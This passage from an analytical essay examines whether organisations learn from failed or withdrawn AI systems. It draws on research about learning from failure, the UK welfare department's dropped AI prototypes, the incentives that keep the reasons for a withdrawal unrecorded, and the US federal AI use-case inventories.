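Frimpong offers several reasons why debris persists. Staff may keep using the system's categories and thresholds as informal good practice, and its outputs may remain in records that influence later decisions. The organisation has often rearranged its work around the system, and employees who relied on it may have lost some of their own judgement. Some may cling to the system's justifications to avoid blame.

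Ordinary effects of organisational memory can lead an institution to keep the habits it acquired from an AI system while forgetting why it abandoned the system. Even bad routines can outlast the people who introduced them. Staff who see a "high risk" label every day will probably remember it better than a cancellation memo they read once.

The evidence for AI debris is limited because Frimpong's paper is conceptual and does not measure it. In one of its two cases, Amazon's hiring tool, Frimpong only infers debris from how such tools might affect an organisation.

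The other case, from the Netherlands, is better documented. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to flag childcare benefit claims for possible fraud, with dual nationality as a risk factor. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and according to government reports that year, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. Frimpong reasonably treats these events as signs of legitimacy, accountability and equity debris, although the algorithm's effects are hard to separate from those of the authority's wider treatment of the families.

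Neither case provides direct evidence of data, procedural or capability debris, the types most closely related to how an institution works. For capability debris, Frimpong at least cites earlier research showing that automation can erode people's skills.

Still, the possibility of debris is reason enough not to treat a shutdown as evidence of learning. A shutdown shows that someone with authority wanted or had to stop using the software, but the system's old classifications may still be affecting people's cases. Investigators could check for this with Frimpong's questions, which also underlie a proposed shutdown protocol. Even an institution with no debris may not have learned anything. The invented agency could compensate every family, delete every label and retrain its investigators, then buy another untested score because nobody had changed the purchasing rules.

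## Whether failure teaches organisations more than success

An organisation could learn both from AI systems that work and from those it abandons, but many managers and researchers believe it learns more from failure. If they are right, an abandoned system is an unusually good opportunity to learn, and not examining it is a serious waste.

The belief that failure teaches organisations more than success combines three claims: failure makes people search for a cause, the search finds the true cause, and organisations keep the resulting knowledge longer than knowledge gained from success.

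The claim about search is the easiest to support, because an organisation that is meeting its targets has little reason to question its routines. Love, Roper and Vahter (2023), in *The dynamics of abandoned innovation activities*, trace the idea at least to Cyert and March, who argued in 1963 that failure is more likely than success to change behaviour. In 2002, for example, insulation broke off NASA's space shuttle Atlantis during launch and damaged a booster. The mission succeeded, and there was little follow-up, according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). Early the next year the same fault destroyed the shuttle Columbia and killed its seven crew. NASA suspended shuttle flights, and investigators went through 30,000 documents, interviewed more than 200 people and recommended 29 changes.

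The deaths may explain that response better than the failure itself. An AI project that wastes money without visibly harming anyone is more like the Atlantis flight, and its owner may not investigate it at all.

It is less clear that the search finds the true cause. Love and colleagues cite research by Baumard and Starbuck, who found that managers tend to treat large failures as one-off events with outside causes and to ignore small ones. The search can also become an effort to find someone to blame. Vinit Desai, who has studied failed rocket launches, warned that managers may fire people instead of treating the failure as a chance to learn.

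### Evidence from rocket launches

*Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) provides the best-known evidence that organisations learn more from failure than from success. It studied organisations that launch satellites and other craft into orbit, where failures are easy to define and hard to hide. According to *Making the Most of Failure*, a summary of the paper in strategy+business, the data covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004. Of these, 426 failed, or about 9%.

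Madsen and Desai used logistic regression, which estimates how the chance of a yes-or-no outcome depends on other factors. They found that organisations with failures on record were less likely to fail than those with none. They found little significant learning from success, but said it might occur in other industries.

They also estimated that organisations still had 89% of what they had learned from failures a year later, but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. If those rates held, learning from failure would take about six years to fall by half, and learning from success would take less than eight months.

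Madsen and Desai estimated these percentages with a model that let experience count for less as it aged and measured how quickly it faded. They did not test engineers or read manuals. The figures therefore describe how well past results predict later launches, and they are only as reliable as the model.

Failure rates can also fall because weak organisations disappear. New companies launching new rockets had a 57% chance of failure on their second flight and 33% on their third, according to The Space Review, which attributed the improvement as much to firms that did not survive their second launch as to learning. In a hypothetical group of ten firms, if five always fail and five fail a fifth of the time, the overall failure rate is 60%. If the five that always fail then close, the rate drops to 20%, although no firm has learned anything.

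### How random data can look like learning

Bennett and Snyder (2017) raised a more fundamental objection in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*. They noticed that studies using large datasets usually found strong learning from failure, while researchers who observed organisations directly thought it rare. One field study concluded that hospitals were not learning from the daily problems their nurses encountered. Bennett and Snyder suspected that the standard statistical method was itself producing some of the apparent learning.

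In its simplest form, that method fits this equation to a series of attempts:

chance that an attempt fails = a + b × (earlier successes) + c × (earlier failures)

Researchers interpret a negative c as learning, because each earlier failure then seems to make another less likely. Bennett and Snyder list Madsen and Desai's paper among the studies that used this kind of model, along with work on railways, airlines and heart surgery.

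Bennett and Snyder tested the method by simulating 1,000 attempts that each had a 1% chance of failing, regardless of earlier results, so there was no learning to detect. In the example they present, six attempts failed, yet the method estimated that each earlier failure reduced the chance of another by about three percentage points, three times the actual risk. The estimate was statistically significant. When they repeated the exercise on 1,000 random datasets, most of the results were significant, although only about 5% should have been.

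The main reason is easiest to see when attempts are grouped by how many failures came before them. The first group ends with the first failure, the second with the second failure, and so on. Every group except possibly the last therefore consists of some successes followed by one failure. Within each of these groups, the failure comes when the count of successes is highest, so successes seem to make failure more likely. The estimated risk then has to drop again at the start of the next group. Since only the count of failures has just risen, the failure appears to have reduced the risk.

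An invented example shows how large the effect can be. An agency runs twelve pilots and every fourth one fails, so its failure rate stays at 25%. Fitting the equation to these results gives b = 0.3 and c = −0.9. Taken literally, each earlier success raises the next pilot's chance of failure by 30 percentage points, and each earlier failure lowers it by 90. An analyst might conclude that the agency learns a great deal from failure and becomes complacent after success, although its results never improve.

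Bennett and Snyder call this the induced slope effect. They also describe a second fault, which economists call the unit root problem. Earlier successes and failures add up to the number of earlier attempts, so the equation is equivalent to one with a time trend and a running total of how far past results departed from the average. Each piece of good or bad luck stays in that total permanently, so the total wanders instead of settling down. Ordinary significance tests do not work for such variables and produce false positives far too often. Bennett and Snyder compare using them to measuring water in Fahrenheit and then checking a Celsius chart to see if it is boiling.

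### Liver transplants

Bennett and Snyder next tried the method on real records of American liver transplants. They counted an operation as a failure if the patient died within a day, which about 1% did. Among 41,704 operations at 99 centres, each earlier death at a centre seemed to reduce the risk to later patients by about 0.17 percentage points. When the researchers replaced the real deaths with random ones, the apparent benefit was about twice as large. Anyone who saw only the real-data result would probably have reported that the centres learned from failure.

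As a remedy, they propose looking at a fixed number of recent attempts instead of the whole history, and counting only failures or only successes. In simulations without learning, this method found none on average. When they built in an improvement of one percentage point for each recent failure, the method recovered that figure.

The corrected method gave no direct evidence of learning across more than 111,000 real transplants. If a patient died within a day of a transplant, the centre's next transplant patient had a risk of dying within a day that was about 0.74 percentage points higher, an increase of roughly two-thirds. Earlier deaths among the centre's previous ten transplants made no clear difference.

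This does not mean that a death makes a centre worse, because a centre that is short of staff for a week could lose two patients for the same reason. The result also does not rule out slow learning. Centres averaged nearly nine days between transplants, so ten operations cover about three months, and a hospital might take longer than that to rewrite a procedure. The data identified centres but not individual surgeons.

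Bennett and Snyder wrote that their work did not necessarily refute earlier studies, which used various controls that might weaken the artefact. The artefact evidently does not determine every finding, since they also mention a study with similar variables that found the opposite of the usual pattern. In that study, by Staats and Gino on heart surgeons, past successes improved a surgeon's results and past failures worsened them.

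The journal that published this criticism gave it a best paper award in 2026. The award committee wrote in *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026* that qualitative studies are more informative here than large samples unless researchers apply the suggested remedies. It added that the flaw could also affect research on other kinds of accumulated experience, such as companies' experience of mergers.

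The launch study is therefore weaker evidence than its size suggests. Its main result, that failures help much more than successes, may reflect real learning, but the standard method tends to produce the same result from random data. Applying the corrected method to the same launches would show how much of the result was real.

### Abandoned projects and temporary teams

Rocket launches are also an unusual setting for learning. Schulze, Barlow and Angus, in *Learning from Failed Innovation Experiments*, note that most evidence of learning comes from settings where failures are rare and their causes fairly clear. They are unsure whether organisations learn from experiments that often fail for obscure reasons. Many AI projects fit that description.

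Love, Roper and Vahter (2020), in *The dynamics of abandoned innovation*, reported that firms that abandoned projects were more innovative in later periods, especially if they had abandoned projects in both of the previous two periods. They interpreted this as a learning effect. But firms that try many ideas will probably both abandon more and succeed more, so the correlation alone does not show that abandoning projects makes firms more innovative.

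In a 2023 paper, Love and colleagues followed Spanish manufacturers from 2008 to 2016. Past abandonment seemed to help firms benefit from more recent abandonment, but almost entirely when they had dropped ideas at the conception stage, before committing much to them. There was little evidence that firms learned from projects they abandoned later, although experience of late abandonment seemed to help when they were creating products new to the market. Love and colleagues concluded that firms get better at weeding out weak ideas early, which is different from learning why a developed project failed. They suggest that managers who have already invested in a project tend to keep investing in it, which makes its lessons harder to absorb.

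If this applies to AI, companies may learn to choose projects better from the many they drop before deployment, but they learn much less from withdrawals that reach the newspapers.

Drug development does not fit that pattern. Garzón‐Vico, Rosier and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Failure and Success Experience on Drug Development*, found that among failures, only late-stage ones improved later development, and that successes helped more than late-stage failures did. One possible explanation is that companies usually end late-stage development with a trial that compares patients who took the drug with patients who did not, so even a failed drug leaves a clear result. An agency that stops using a fraud-scoring system seldom has such evidence.

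Hollywood shows what can happen when nobody collects such information. In *The Role of Success and Failure in Fluid Teams*, Muthulingam and Rajaram (2026) studied 2,091 films released in the United States between 1999 and 2018, about 41% of which lost money. They calculated the past profits and losses of the people in five important roles on each film. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *In Hollywood, Teams Don't Stick Together Long Enough to Learn From Failure*, an extra $1 million of past success in a team's record was associated with about $126,000 more profit on its next film, while an extra $1 million of past losses was associated with about $448,000 less.

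These results do not prove that failure made anyone worse at making films, because people with poor records may be less able or get worse projects. Muthulingam and Rajaram checked for differences in the projects people were assigned to, and their findings held. They suspect film crews learn little because they disband before the box-office results arrive, blame losses on other people or outside events, and have no routine for reviewing a flop. AI project teams often break up in the same way. If the data scientists leave at launch and the complaints arrive a year later, the people who could best explain the failure may never hear about it.

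### How people react to their own failures

Organisations learn through their members, so it matters whether individuals learn from failure. In 2019 the psychologists Lauren Eskreis-Winkler and Ayelet Fishbach reported experiments in which people answered questions with two possible answers and then heard whether they had been right or wrong. Either response revealed the correct answer, but in a later test people remembered less from the questions they had got wrong. When they watched someone else answer, they learned as much from that person's wrong answers as from the right ones. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach concluded that people stop paying attention when they fail because failure threatens their self-esteem.

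A short quiz is very different from a failed two-year project, but there is also some evidence from working life. Davis's *Tepper School Study Finds Not All Failures Lead to Learning* describes research by Sunkee Lee and Jisoo Park on more than 300 heart surgeons in California. Surgeons' results improved as they lost more patients, but only up to a point, after which further deaths were associated with worse results. Surgeons with elite training or certified expertise reached that point later. Lee and Park think that repeated failure gives people more to learn from but reduces their motivation to learn. Because their analysis relies on accumulated failures, Bennett and Snyder's warning may apply to it too. Patient deaths are also more distressing than most failures at work.

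Failure sometimes seems to help individuals. Northwestern University researchers reported that setbacks early in a scientist's career promoted later success, according to Lab Manager's *Science Proves That What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Stronger*. But the laboratory evidence is a practical reason for managers not to leave the explanation of a failure entirely to the people responsible for it, who know the most about the system but may be the least able to think about it calmly. Colleagues who were not involved could help, which is part of the case for structured reviews.

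### One withdrawal, several explanations

Even a calm and honest team may be unable to work out why its AI system failed, because it has only one case. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how organisations interpret rare events. An organisation needs its members to agree on what happened and needs their interpretation to be correct, but one can happen without the other. For example, everyone at an agency might accept that the vendor supplied a poor model, partly because that explanation offends nobody in the room.

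At least three explanations fit the failure of Amazon's hiring tool, whose recommendations were close to random. The data may have been bad, since most of the résumés came from men. The task may have been impossible, if résumés contain too little information to show who will do a job well. Or the project may have been badly managed, perhaps because a small team spread its effort over 500 models. Each explanation implies a different response: collecting better data, no longer scoring résumés, or trying again with a smaller project.

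The withdrawal itself is weak evidence about which of the three explanations is right. Suppose a manager thinks they are equally likely, and that each would have led to withdrawal 90% of the time. Learning that the company withdrew the tool leaves the probability of each at 33%. Now suppose the manager discovers that a simple formula, fitted to the same résumés, did much better than the tool. If the manager would expect this 80% of the time under bad management, but only 10% of the time under either of the other explanations, the probability that management was at fault rises from 33% to 80%.

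Luck can also mislead organisations. In *Opportunity, Motivation, and Ability to Learn from Failures and Errors*, Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet (2018) call bad outcomes that follow a correct process "spurious failures" and good outcomes that follow a faulty one "spurious successes". For example, a sound fraud detector might look useless in a three-month pilot that happened to include very little fraud, while a useless one might look impressive if staff were already investigating the people it flagged.

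The table gives some records that would help to tell the three explanations apart.

| Record | If the data were bad | If the task was impossible | If management was weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a simple formula fitted to the same data | Close to chance | Close to chance | Better than the AI system |
| Accuracy of the formula when fitted to a small set of new, carefully checked cases | Much better than before | Still close to chance | About the same as before |
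| Dated warnings from staff, with managers' responses | Staff reported faulty records | Staff reported that nothing predicted the outcome | Staff reported faults that managers could have fixed but left alone |
| Results of related projects | Other teams using the same data failed | Other organisations attempting the same task failed | The same managers' other projects failed |

Real projects may have several of these problems at once, so the answers will seldom be this clear. But the first two tests are easy to run while a team still has its data and staff, and may be impossible a year after the shutdown.

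The organisation also needs records of projects that succeeded. If nine out of ten abandoned AI projects had no senior manager in charge, an investigator might conclude that this caused the failures. But if nine out of ten successful projects had none either, the lack of a senior manager doesn't explain why the others were abandoned. The related projects in the table's last row are useful only if someone has recorded all of them, including any that succeeded.

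March and colleagues discuss how organisations can make up for having few cases by studying each one in more detail or by simulating events that did not happen. Both are easier with software than with rockets. An agency that keeps a copy of its withdrawn system, the cases it scored and their outcomes can rerun the system with one thing changed, such as the training data or the threshold for an investigation. A single project may also contain many smaller cases. Amazon, for example, could have checked whether its models made better recommendations when they had more résumés to learn from. If they did, too little data was probably part of the problem. If all 500 models were equally poor, more résumés of the same kind would probably not have helped.

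## Why the reasons for a withdrawal go unrecorded

The records that would show why an AI system failed mostly take little effort to keep while the project is running, but organisations have a poor history of keeping them. *Learning from Abandoned Information Systems Development Projects* (Ewusi-Mensah and Przasnyski, 1995) surveyed companies about what they did after abandoning a software project. Most kept no records of their failed projects and made no formal effort to understand what had gone wrong. The survey is three decades old and covered information systems in general, but there is no obvious extra reason to keep records of AI projects.

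When an organisation does not explain why it abandoned a system, it may never have found out the reason, somebody may have known the reason but not written it down, or the organisation may have a written account that it has not released. Outsiders usually cannot tell which. This matters because a freedom of information request, which asks a public body for documents it holds, is useless if nobody wrote the reason down.

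### When nobody found out

An organisation cannot say how far a tool fell short if it never decided what the tool should achieve. Chappidi and Singh list undefined or unsuitable success criteria, unmeasurable targets and an inability to run an evaluation among the factors that can lead to abandonment. Earlier information systems projects had the same problem. *Critical Issues in Abandoned Information Systems Development Projects* (Ewusi-Mensah, 1997) describes an electronics distributor that spent more than two years on a new information system before cancelling it. Its vice-president of marketing recalled that there had been "no firm established goals" for the project and no real consensus on what they should be.

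Missing baselines cause the same difficulty. Suppose an agency tries a chatbot that finds guidance for its staff, who take four minutes to answer each query with it. If nobody timed them before the trial, the agency can't tell whether the chatbot made them faster or slower.

Even with a baseline, a team may not know whether a tool worked if its trial covered too few cases. If staff normally make mistakes in 3% of cases and the tool cuts this to 2%, a trial of 200 cases would produce about four mistakes instead of six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Detecting the improvement reliably would take nearly 4,000 cases with the tool and as many without it.

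The UK Government Digital Service's *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026), a review of a set of AI projects across departments, lists "difficulties evidencing value early on" among the barriers that teams often met. Many earlier pilots probably began without much advice on measurement. In March 2024, 70% of the government bodies that answered an official survey were piloting or planning AI tools. A year later, the Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025), a report by members of parliament who scrutinise public spending, still described the government's guidance on evaluating such tools as recent.

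### Known but not written down

In other projects somebody knows what went wrong, but the knowledge is lost when the team leaves. Ewusi-Mensah urged executives to investigate a cancelled project as soon as possible, preferably before telling the team of the cancellation, because memories fade and former employees are hard to track down. *How do organisations learn from projects?* repeats an example from 1967, in which an executive moved from a closing project to a new one and found people making the same mistakes he had seen three years earlier, which a newer employee would not have recognised.

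Writing an account of the failure also takes time, and a project's budget usually ends with the project. Managers want the people who could explain it to start on other work.

Some reasons are awkward to put on paper. *On Information Systems Project Abandonment* (Ewusi-Mensah and Przasnyski, 1991) found that companies dropped projects for many combinations of reasons, but that behavioural, political or organisational issues dominated most companies' decisions. It takes more courage to write in a closing memo that two directors would not cooperate, or that the project's sponsor had lost interest, than to report a cost overrun.

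Speaking openly about a failed project is risky if managers punish the people involved. Ewusi-Mensah reported that companies frequently fired or demoted key staff when they abandoned a project, which intimidated even the colleagues who kept their jobs, and argued that this was often the basis for a "code of silence" about failure in the computer industry.

Sometimes the official record describes a failure as a success. *Why Did Your Project Fail?* analysed 70 software projects in the United States, Australia and Chile that their developers considered failures. In some organisations, no project manager could admit to having run a failed project, and managers insisted that projects had succeeded even when they had produced none of the intended benefits. The evidence for this comes from conversations, so it does not show how common such claims were. The researchers believed that this political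 climate was one reason why companies rarely held reviews. Anyone searching these companies' files for failed projects would miss some of them.

Good files can also omit the cause. *Software engineering projects may fail before they are started* (2010) examined all the documents from five cancelled projects. In the four that were for external customers, the underlying cause arose before the project began and did not appear in the normal project documents. Five projects are too few to establish a general pattern. The same thing could easily happen with AI, though, because an agency often decides that software can predict fraud or child abuse while it is still talking to vendors, and that decision has become an assumption by the time anyone opens a project file.

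Official record-keeping rules often don't cover experiments. UK government departments must publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public, or that interacts with the public directly. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, told the UK's information regulator, the ICO, that its publication plan excluded tools that had not progressed beyond a proof of concept, according to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2025). Under that plan, a team that closes an experiment at that stage doesn't have to publish a record.

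Even a small experiment can leave a useful record. Social Security Scotland, a benefits agency, wrote a report on a chatbot that ran on a single laptop. The report lists the features the team built, including one they never tested, and others they considered but left out.

### Written down but not released

In *The Blame Game* (2011), the political scientist Christopher Hood distinguishes three kinds of strategy that officials can use to avoid blame. Presentational strategies control what the public hears and when, agency strategies place responsibility with somebody else, and policy strategies rely on procedures that are hard to criticise. The owner of a failed AI system can use any of the three, by announcing the withdrawal on a busy news day, blaming the vendor, or pointing out that it followed the official guidance. Frimpong argues that organisations avoid assigning responsibility for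 withdrawn systems because they fear legal and reputational damage, and that they therefore cannot learn from the failure. The argument is theoretical, but it matches what Ewusi-Mensah observed in software companies.

Litigation gives organisations a more specific reason to keep quiet, because opponents can use an employee's candid account against them in court. Yet lawsuits also bring failures into the open. In 1988 Hilton, Marriott, Budget Rent-A-Car and a subsidiary of American Airlines' parent company started building a travel reservation system called Confirm. They cancelled it in 1992, after it had cost $125 million, and the dispute went to court. The parent company's chief executive wrote to the partners that managers had apparently concealed technical and performance problems, while the subsidiary alleged in its lawsuit that the partners had staffed the project badly. Both had an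 interest in the outcome, so neither account is reliable alone, but outsiders can learn far more from the two together than from a quiet cancellation. Most abandoned AI projects never reach court, so the fear of litigation discourages openness about them and no lawsuit reveals what went wrong.

Commercial secrecy can also keep an account of a withdrawal private. The UK's publication rules are designed to protect intellectual property, security and privacy, and they do not require departments to release anything that freedom of information law exempts. Sometimes only the vendor may have the information. In *DWP AI*, Dent (2025) asked the DWP about Whitemail, a tool it still uses to find vulnerable people by scanning their letters. The department replied that the tool was "pre-trained". Dent could not tell who had trained it or on what data, and asked whether the department knew.

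### The UK welfare department's prototypes

DWP began testing generative AI in June 2023 and said in slides about the programme that it would adopt AI transparently. One prototype, A-cubed, helped jobcentre staff find guidance. Another, Aigent, summarised evidence for decisions on personal independence payment, a disability benefit. According to Tech Monitor, the department's annual report presented both as successful proofs of concept.

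In January 2025, The Guardian revealed through freedom of information requests that the DWP had dropped at least six AI prototypes, including these two. Tech Monitor attributed the closures to problems with scalability, reliability and testing. Toth (2025), in *AI use for welfare system in doubt as scale of DWP setbacks*, quoted a government spokesperson's reply that proofs of concept were deliberately short, that not all were expected to last, and that "the learning from them can be used in the future". The spokesperson did not say what the department had learned or why any particular prototype had ended.

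The department had already disclosed one of the closures on 5 December 2024, more than seven weeks before the press reports, when a junior minister answered a written parliamentary question about A-cubed. Western (2024), in *Department for Work and Pensions*, said that the department had discontinued the prototype after completing the test successfully, and that this was "standard practice". A newer tool, DWP Ask, incorporated lessons from the prototype.

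The minister's account and the press reports could both be true, because a test can show that an idea is feasible and that the prototype is too unreliable for thousands of staff. But the minister did not describe any of the lessons, so another department planning a similar assistant could not have used them.

Dent had made separate requests about the same tools. From the replies, Dent learned that A-cubed ran at a few test sites, that staff were told not to enter personal information, and that the DWP was using some lessons from A-cubed to build Ask. The department did not explain why it had dropped an earlier plan for A-cubed to draw on its correspondence with claimants. Dent received very little about Aigent. Dent approved of the department's willingness to stop using tools that performed poorly, but objected that the public knew about it only through such requests.

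The DWP evidently kept some knowledge of why A-cubed ended, because it used that knowledge in a successor. Outsiders cannot tell whether it kept similar knowledge about Aigent. The developers may have written a frank evaluation that the department has not released, or they may not have written one. Toth described the remaining prototypes only by their purposes, such as staff training and better communication systems.

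Another request shows how little may exist on paper. Two days after Toth's article, someone asked the DWP for a list of the AI tools it planned to enter in the government's public repository, a timetable for entering them, and any assessment of why it had not yet complied. The DWP refused to release the list and said it held no information on the other two. The requirement to publish had been in force for almost a year.

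### Five organisations and one failure each

Even an organisation that has a clear written account may have little reason to publish it. Suppose that five organisations have each abandoned an AI system and know why. An organisation that publishes its reason loses 2 points, through embarrassment and staff time, and each of the other four gains 1 point, through mistakes avoided. If all five publish, each gains 4 points and loses 2, so it ends with 2. If none publishes, each ends with 0. But whatever the others do, an organisation ends with 2 more points if it doesn't publish.

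| Number of others that publish | Result if it publishes | Result if it stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |

Each of the five organisations always does 2 points better by staying silent. But if all five stay silent, each ends with 0, whereas each could have had 2 if they had all spoken up. Economists call this a collective action problem.

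The conclusion doesn't depend on the cost being as high as 2. At a cost of 0.5, silence is still better by 0.5 in every row. Lowering the cost of disclosure therefore helps only if the publisher also gains something from disclosing or loses something by staying silent.

Explaining a withdrawal can damage some organisations far more than others. In spring 2026 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology told a parliamentary committee that it had closed several AI pilots, according to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026). They included Redbox, which summarised policy for civil servants, and Caddy, a chatbot for advisers at a charity. The minister, Ian Murray, said the pilots had shown that AI could improve efficiency, but that more modern, widely available platforms had superseded several of them. This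 explanation blamed nobody and probably did the department little damage. An agency that had to admit to wrongly accusing thousands of claimants would face lawsuits and resignations. If organisations publish their reasons only when doing so does them little damage, the public will mostly hear about pilots that better products superseded, and seldom about failures that harmed people.

Silence can also harm an organisation. If there is a 40% chance that a journalist will discover the failure, and discovery would do 5 points of damage, then silence does 2 points of damage on average, as much as publishing. The DWP's experience suggests that discovery is worse than disclosure, since the minister's dry answer about A-cubed appeared weeks before headlines about "setbacks". The comparison is imperfect because the later stories covered more prototypes. Private companies have less to fear, because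 freedom of information laws generally do not apply to them and most of their abandoned projects never had outside users who might complain.

The benefit to others is just as uncertain. If only one of the other four organisations is planning anything similar, publication gains that organisation 1 point and loses the publisher 2, so the group is better off without it. The benefit is probably larger among UK departments. The Public Accounts Committee warned in 2025 that the government had no systematic way of gathering and sharing lessons from pilots, and risked duplicating effort. GDS reported the following year that departments had repeatedly done similar work in parallel.

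A published lesson must also be specific enough to use. The GDS review mentions procurement constraints and unprepared data but does not name any failed project, so a team building an assistant for disability benefits could not learn from it what went wrong with Aigent.

Organisations that deal with one another repeatedly might cooperate voluntarily. Suppose the five expect new failures to share every year, and each will permanently stop publishing if any of the others stays silent. An organisation that stays silent gains 4 points this year and nothing afterwards, while one that keeps publishing gains 2 points every year. Publishing is at least as good if the arrangement always has at least a 50% chance of lasting another year. But the threat works only if the others can tell when someone is withholding failures. Nobody outside an organisation knows how many AI projects it has abandoned,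 so it can keep quiet about the worst ones and appear to cooperate.

The five players may also be departments of the same government. All the benefits and losses then fall to that government, so it gains a net 2 points from each disclosure and could order the departments to publish. Governments' reluctance to do this suggests that ministers and officials mind personal embarrassment more than they value savings in someone else's department.

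The argument explains why organisations don't publish, but not why the companies in the 1995 survey kept no records for themselves. An internal record benefits the organisation that makes it, and competitors need never see it. But the same incentives may apply inside the organisation. A manager who writes a candid account of a failure risks demotion, while the benefits go to colleagues on later projects.

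### When discretion is reasonable

Some secrecy helps organisations learn. People will not speak frankly to an investigator if they expect their words to be published or used to dismiss them. Ewusi-Mensah wanted companies to promise everyone on an abandoned project that there would be no recriminations, and to report the root causes in industry publications. These aims are compatible if the interview notes stay private and the conclusions do not identify individuals. In a small team, however, readers can often guess who made a decision.

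Agencies also have good reason to withhold some details of fraud detection models. Suppose an agency withdraws a model that treated several claims from the same phone number as suspicious. Publishing that detail would help fraudsters avoid detection, especially if the agency's next system used the same signal. But the agency could still report that the model had found fraud no more often than random checks, which is what other agencies most need to know.

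Dropping a weak prototype is often the right decision, but the press can still present it as a failure. Officials who expect such coverage may also attempt fewer prototypes, or keep weak ones running to avoid announcing their end.

The DWP's reasons for withholding its list of tools were mostly about timing. It told the regulator that it wanted to publish once it was confident the information was clear and not misleading, that each record had to pass internal checks, and that early release could cause misunderstandings that explanatory notes would not prevent. These are sensible concerns about a detailed technical record.

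In September 2025 the ICO nevertheless ordered the DWP to release the list, apart from what it had already published. The regulator accepted that public bodies could reasonably plan their publications. But it found that withholding the names indefinitely was not fair to everyone concerned, because the request was only for the tools' names, some of the tools were already in use or close to being put out to tender, and the DWP had set no date for publishing the rest. The order covered only tools the DWP had planned to put in the repository, so it excluded abandoned prototypes that had never got past the concept stage.

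## Public registers and incident databases

Public registers list the AI systems that government bodies use, and can include systems that nobody has complained about. A department may have to list a system even if it gives no reason for withdrawing it. Incident databases cover harms and controversies, and their editors work mostly from news stories. Either kind of record could help the next team that attempts something similar, but only if the entry stays available after the system is gone and explains why it was withdrawn.

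### The US federal inventory

An executive order of December 2020 required US federal agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI "use cases", the tasks for which they use AI or plan to. Congress later wrote the requirement into law. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. The 2025 inventory has 3,611 entries from 41 agencies, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a website that reconstructs the inventory from the government's data file.

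The White House Office of Management and Budget sets the rules for federal agencies' AI inventories. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use as "retired" if the agency listed it the year before and has since stopped developing or using it. The agency must list the use as retired once and may then leave it out of later inventories, but it may never give the use's identification number to another system. Agencies need not list a tool that they start and drop between two inventories.

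The guidance lists 32 fields that an entry may have to fill in, including the problem the AI is meant to solve, the expected benefits, the start date and the vendor. No field covers why or when an agency stopped using a system, or how well the system worked. Nine of the fields concern safeguards such as testing and appeals. Agencies must complete these only for "high-impact" uses in full deployment, meaning uses that serve as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Once an agency retires such a use, it no longer has to complete the safeguard fields.

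OMB lets agencies withhold an entry on legal grounds, such as the exemptions in freedom of information law, but not to conceal inefficiency or administrative error, or to "prevent embarrassment". Few governments address blame avoidance so directly. But the rule covers only what the form asks for, so an agency can list an embarrassing failure as "retired" and add nothing.

Federal agencies marked roughly 9% of the 2025 entries as retired, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. AI Analytics counts 314. The 9% understates how often agencies abandoned AI uses, because the total includes many new projects and only uses from the previous year's list can count as retired. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that the 2025 total was 69% higher than the 2024 total. Together, these figures imply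 that the 2024 list had about 2,100 entries. If all the retired uses came from that list, agencies stopped about 15% of them within a year.

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) reported 72 of the 314 retired uses. It had listed 227 uses in 2024, so it retired almost a third of them, as Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026) pointed out. VA's active uses still rose from 130 to 138. VA may never have put most of the 72 into use, or it may have replaced working systems with new ones. An entry marked "Retired" no longer shows the earlier stage, so a reader often has to find the previous year's entry to learn whether VA withdrew a working system or dropped an idea.

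One of the 72 was MARS, a tool for sorting technical support tickets from VA's new health records system by whether they might affect patient safety. In 2024 VA listed MARS as "initiated" and explained that staff would struggle to review the tickets by hand as more hospitals adopted the records system. VA then retired the tool as it prepared to install the records system at 13 more facilities, so the problem had presumably not gone away. Another hospital network with the same problem would want to know whether MARS missed tickets that affected patient safety, cost too much or was replaced by something better.

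Some systems listed as "retired" were never abandoned. The campaign group Just Futures Law reviewed the 2024 AI inventory of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), and Shah (2025), in *Five Findings from an Analysis*, reported that the department had ended some of the retired uses but had reclassified others as not being AI. The reclassified systems may still be running. Earlier inventories had similar problems. GAO, Congress's auditor, found in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that 15 of the 20 agency inventories it examined had incomplete or inaccurate data, and that two agencies had listed uses they later decided were not AI.

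### What a retired entry contains

DHS's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025), in a copy saved that January, has a typical entry for a discontinued program. DHS wrote the program, SenTop, to find topics and mood in free-text survey answers. The entry is labeled "No Longer in Use", lists the stage as "Disposal", and repeats the description from earlier inventories, but gives no end date or reason. According to the description, one person ran SenTop whenever a customer asked for it. That is the only clue to why its use ended, and perhaps that person left or customers stopped asking.

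Even so, this was better than what OMB now requires, because DHS had decided to keep old entries. In *AI at DHS*, Hysen (2024), then the department's chief AI officer, explained that DHS still provided information about uses from previous inventories "even if they were never deployed". When the department merged two similar entries on detecting cyberattacks, Hysen gave the old and new identification numbers so that readers could follow the change. Hysen also explained, in half a sentence, that for budget reasons DHS would stop using Fivecast ONYX, which searches social media for information about people under investigation.

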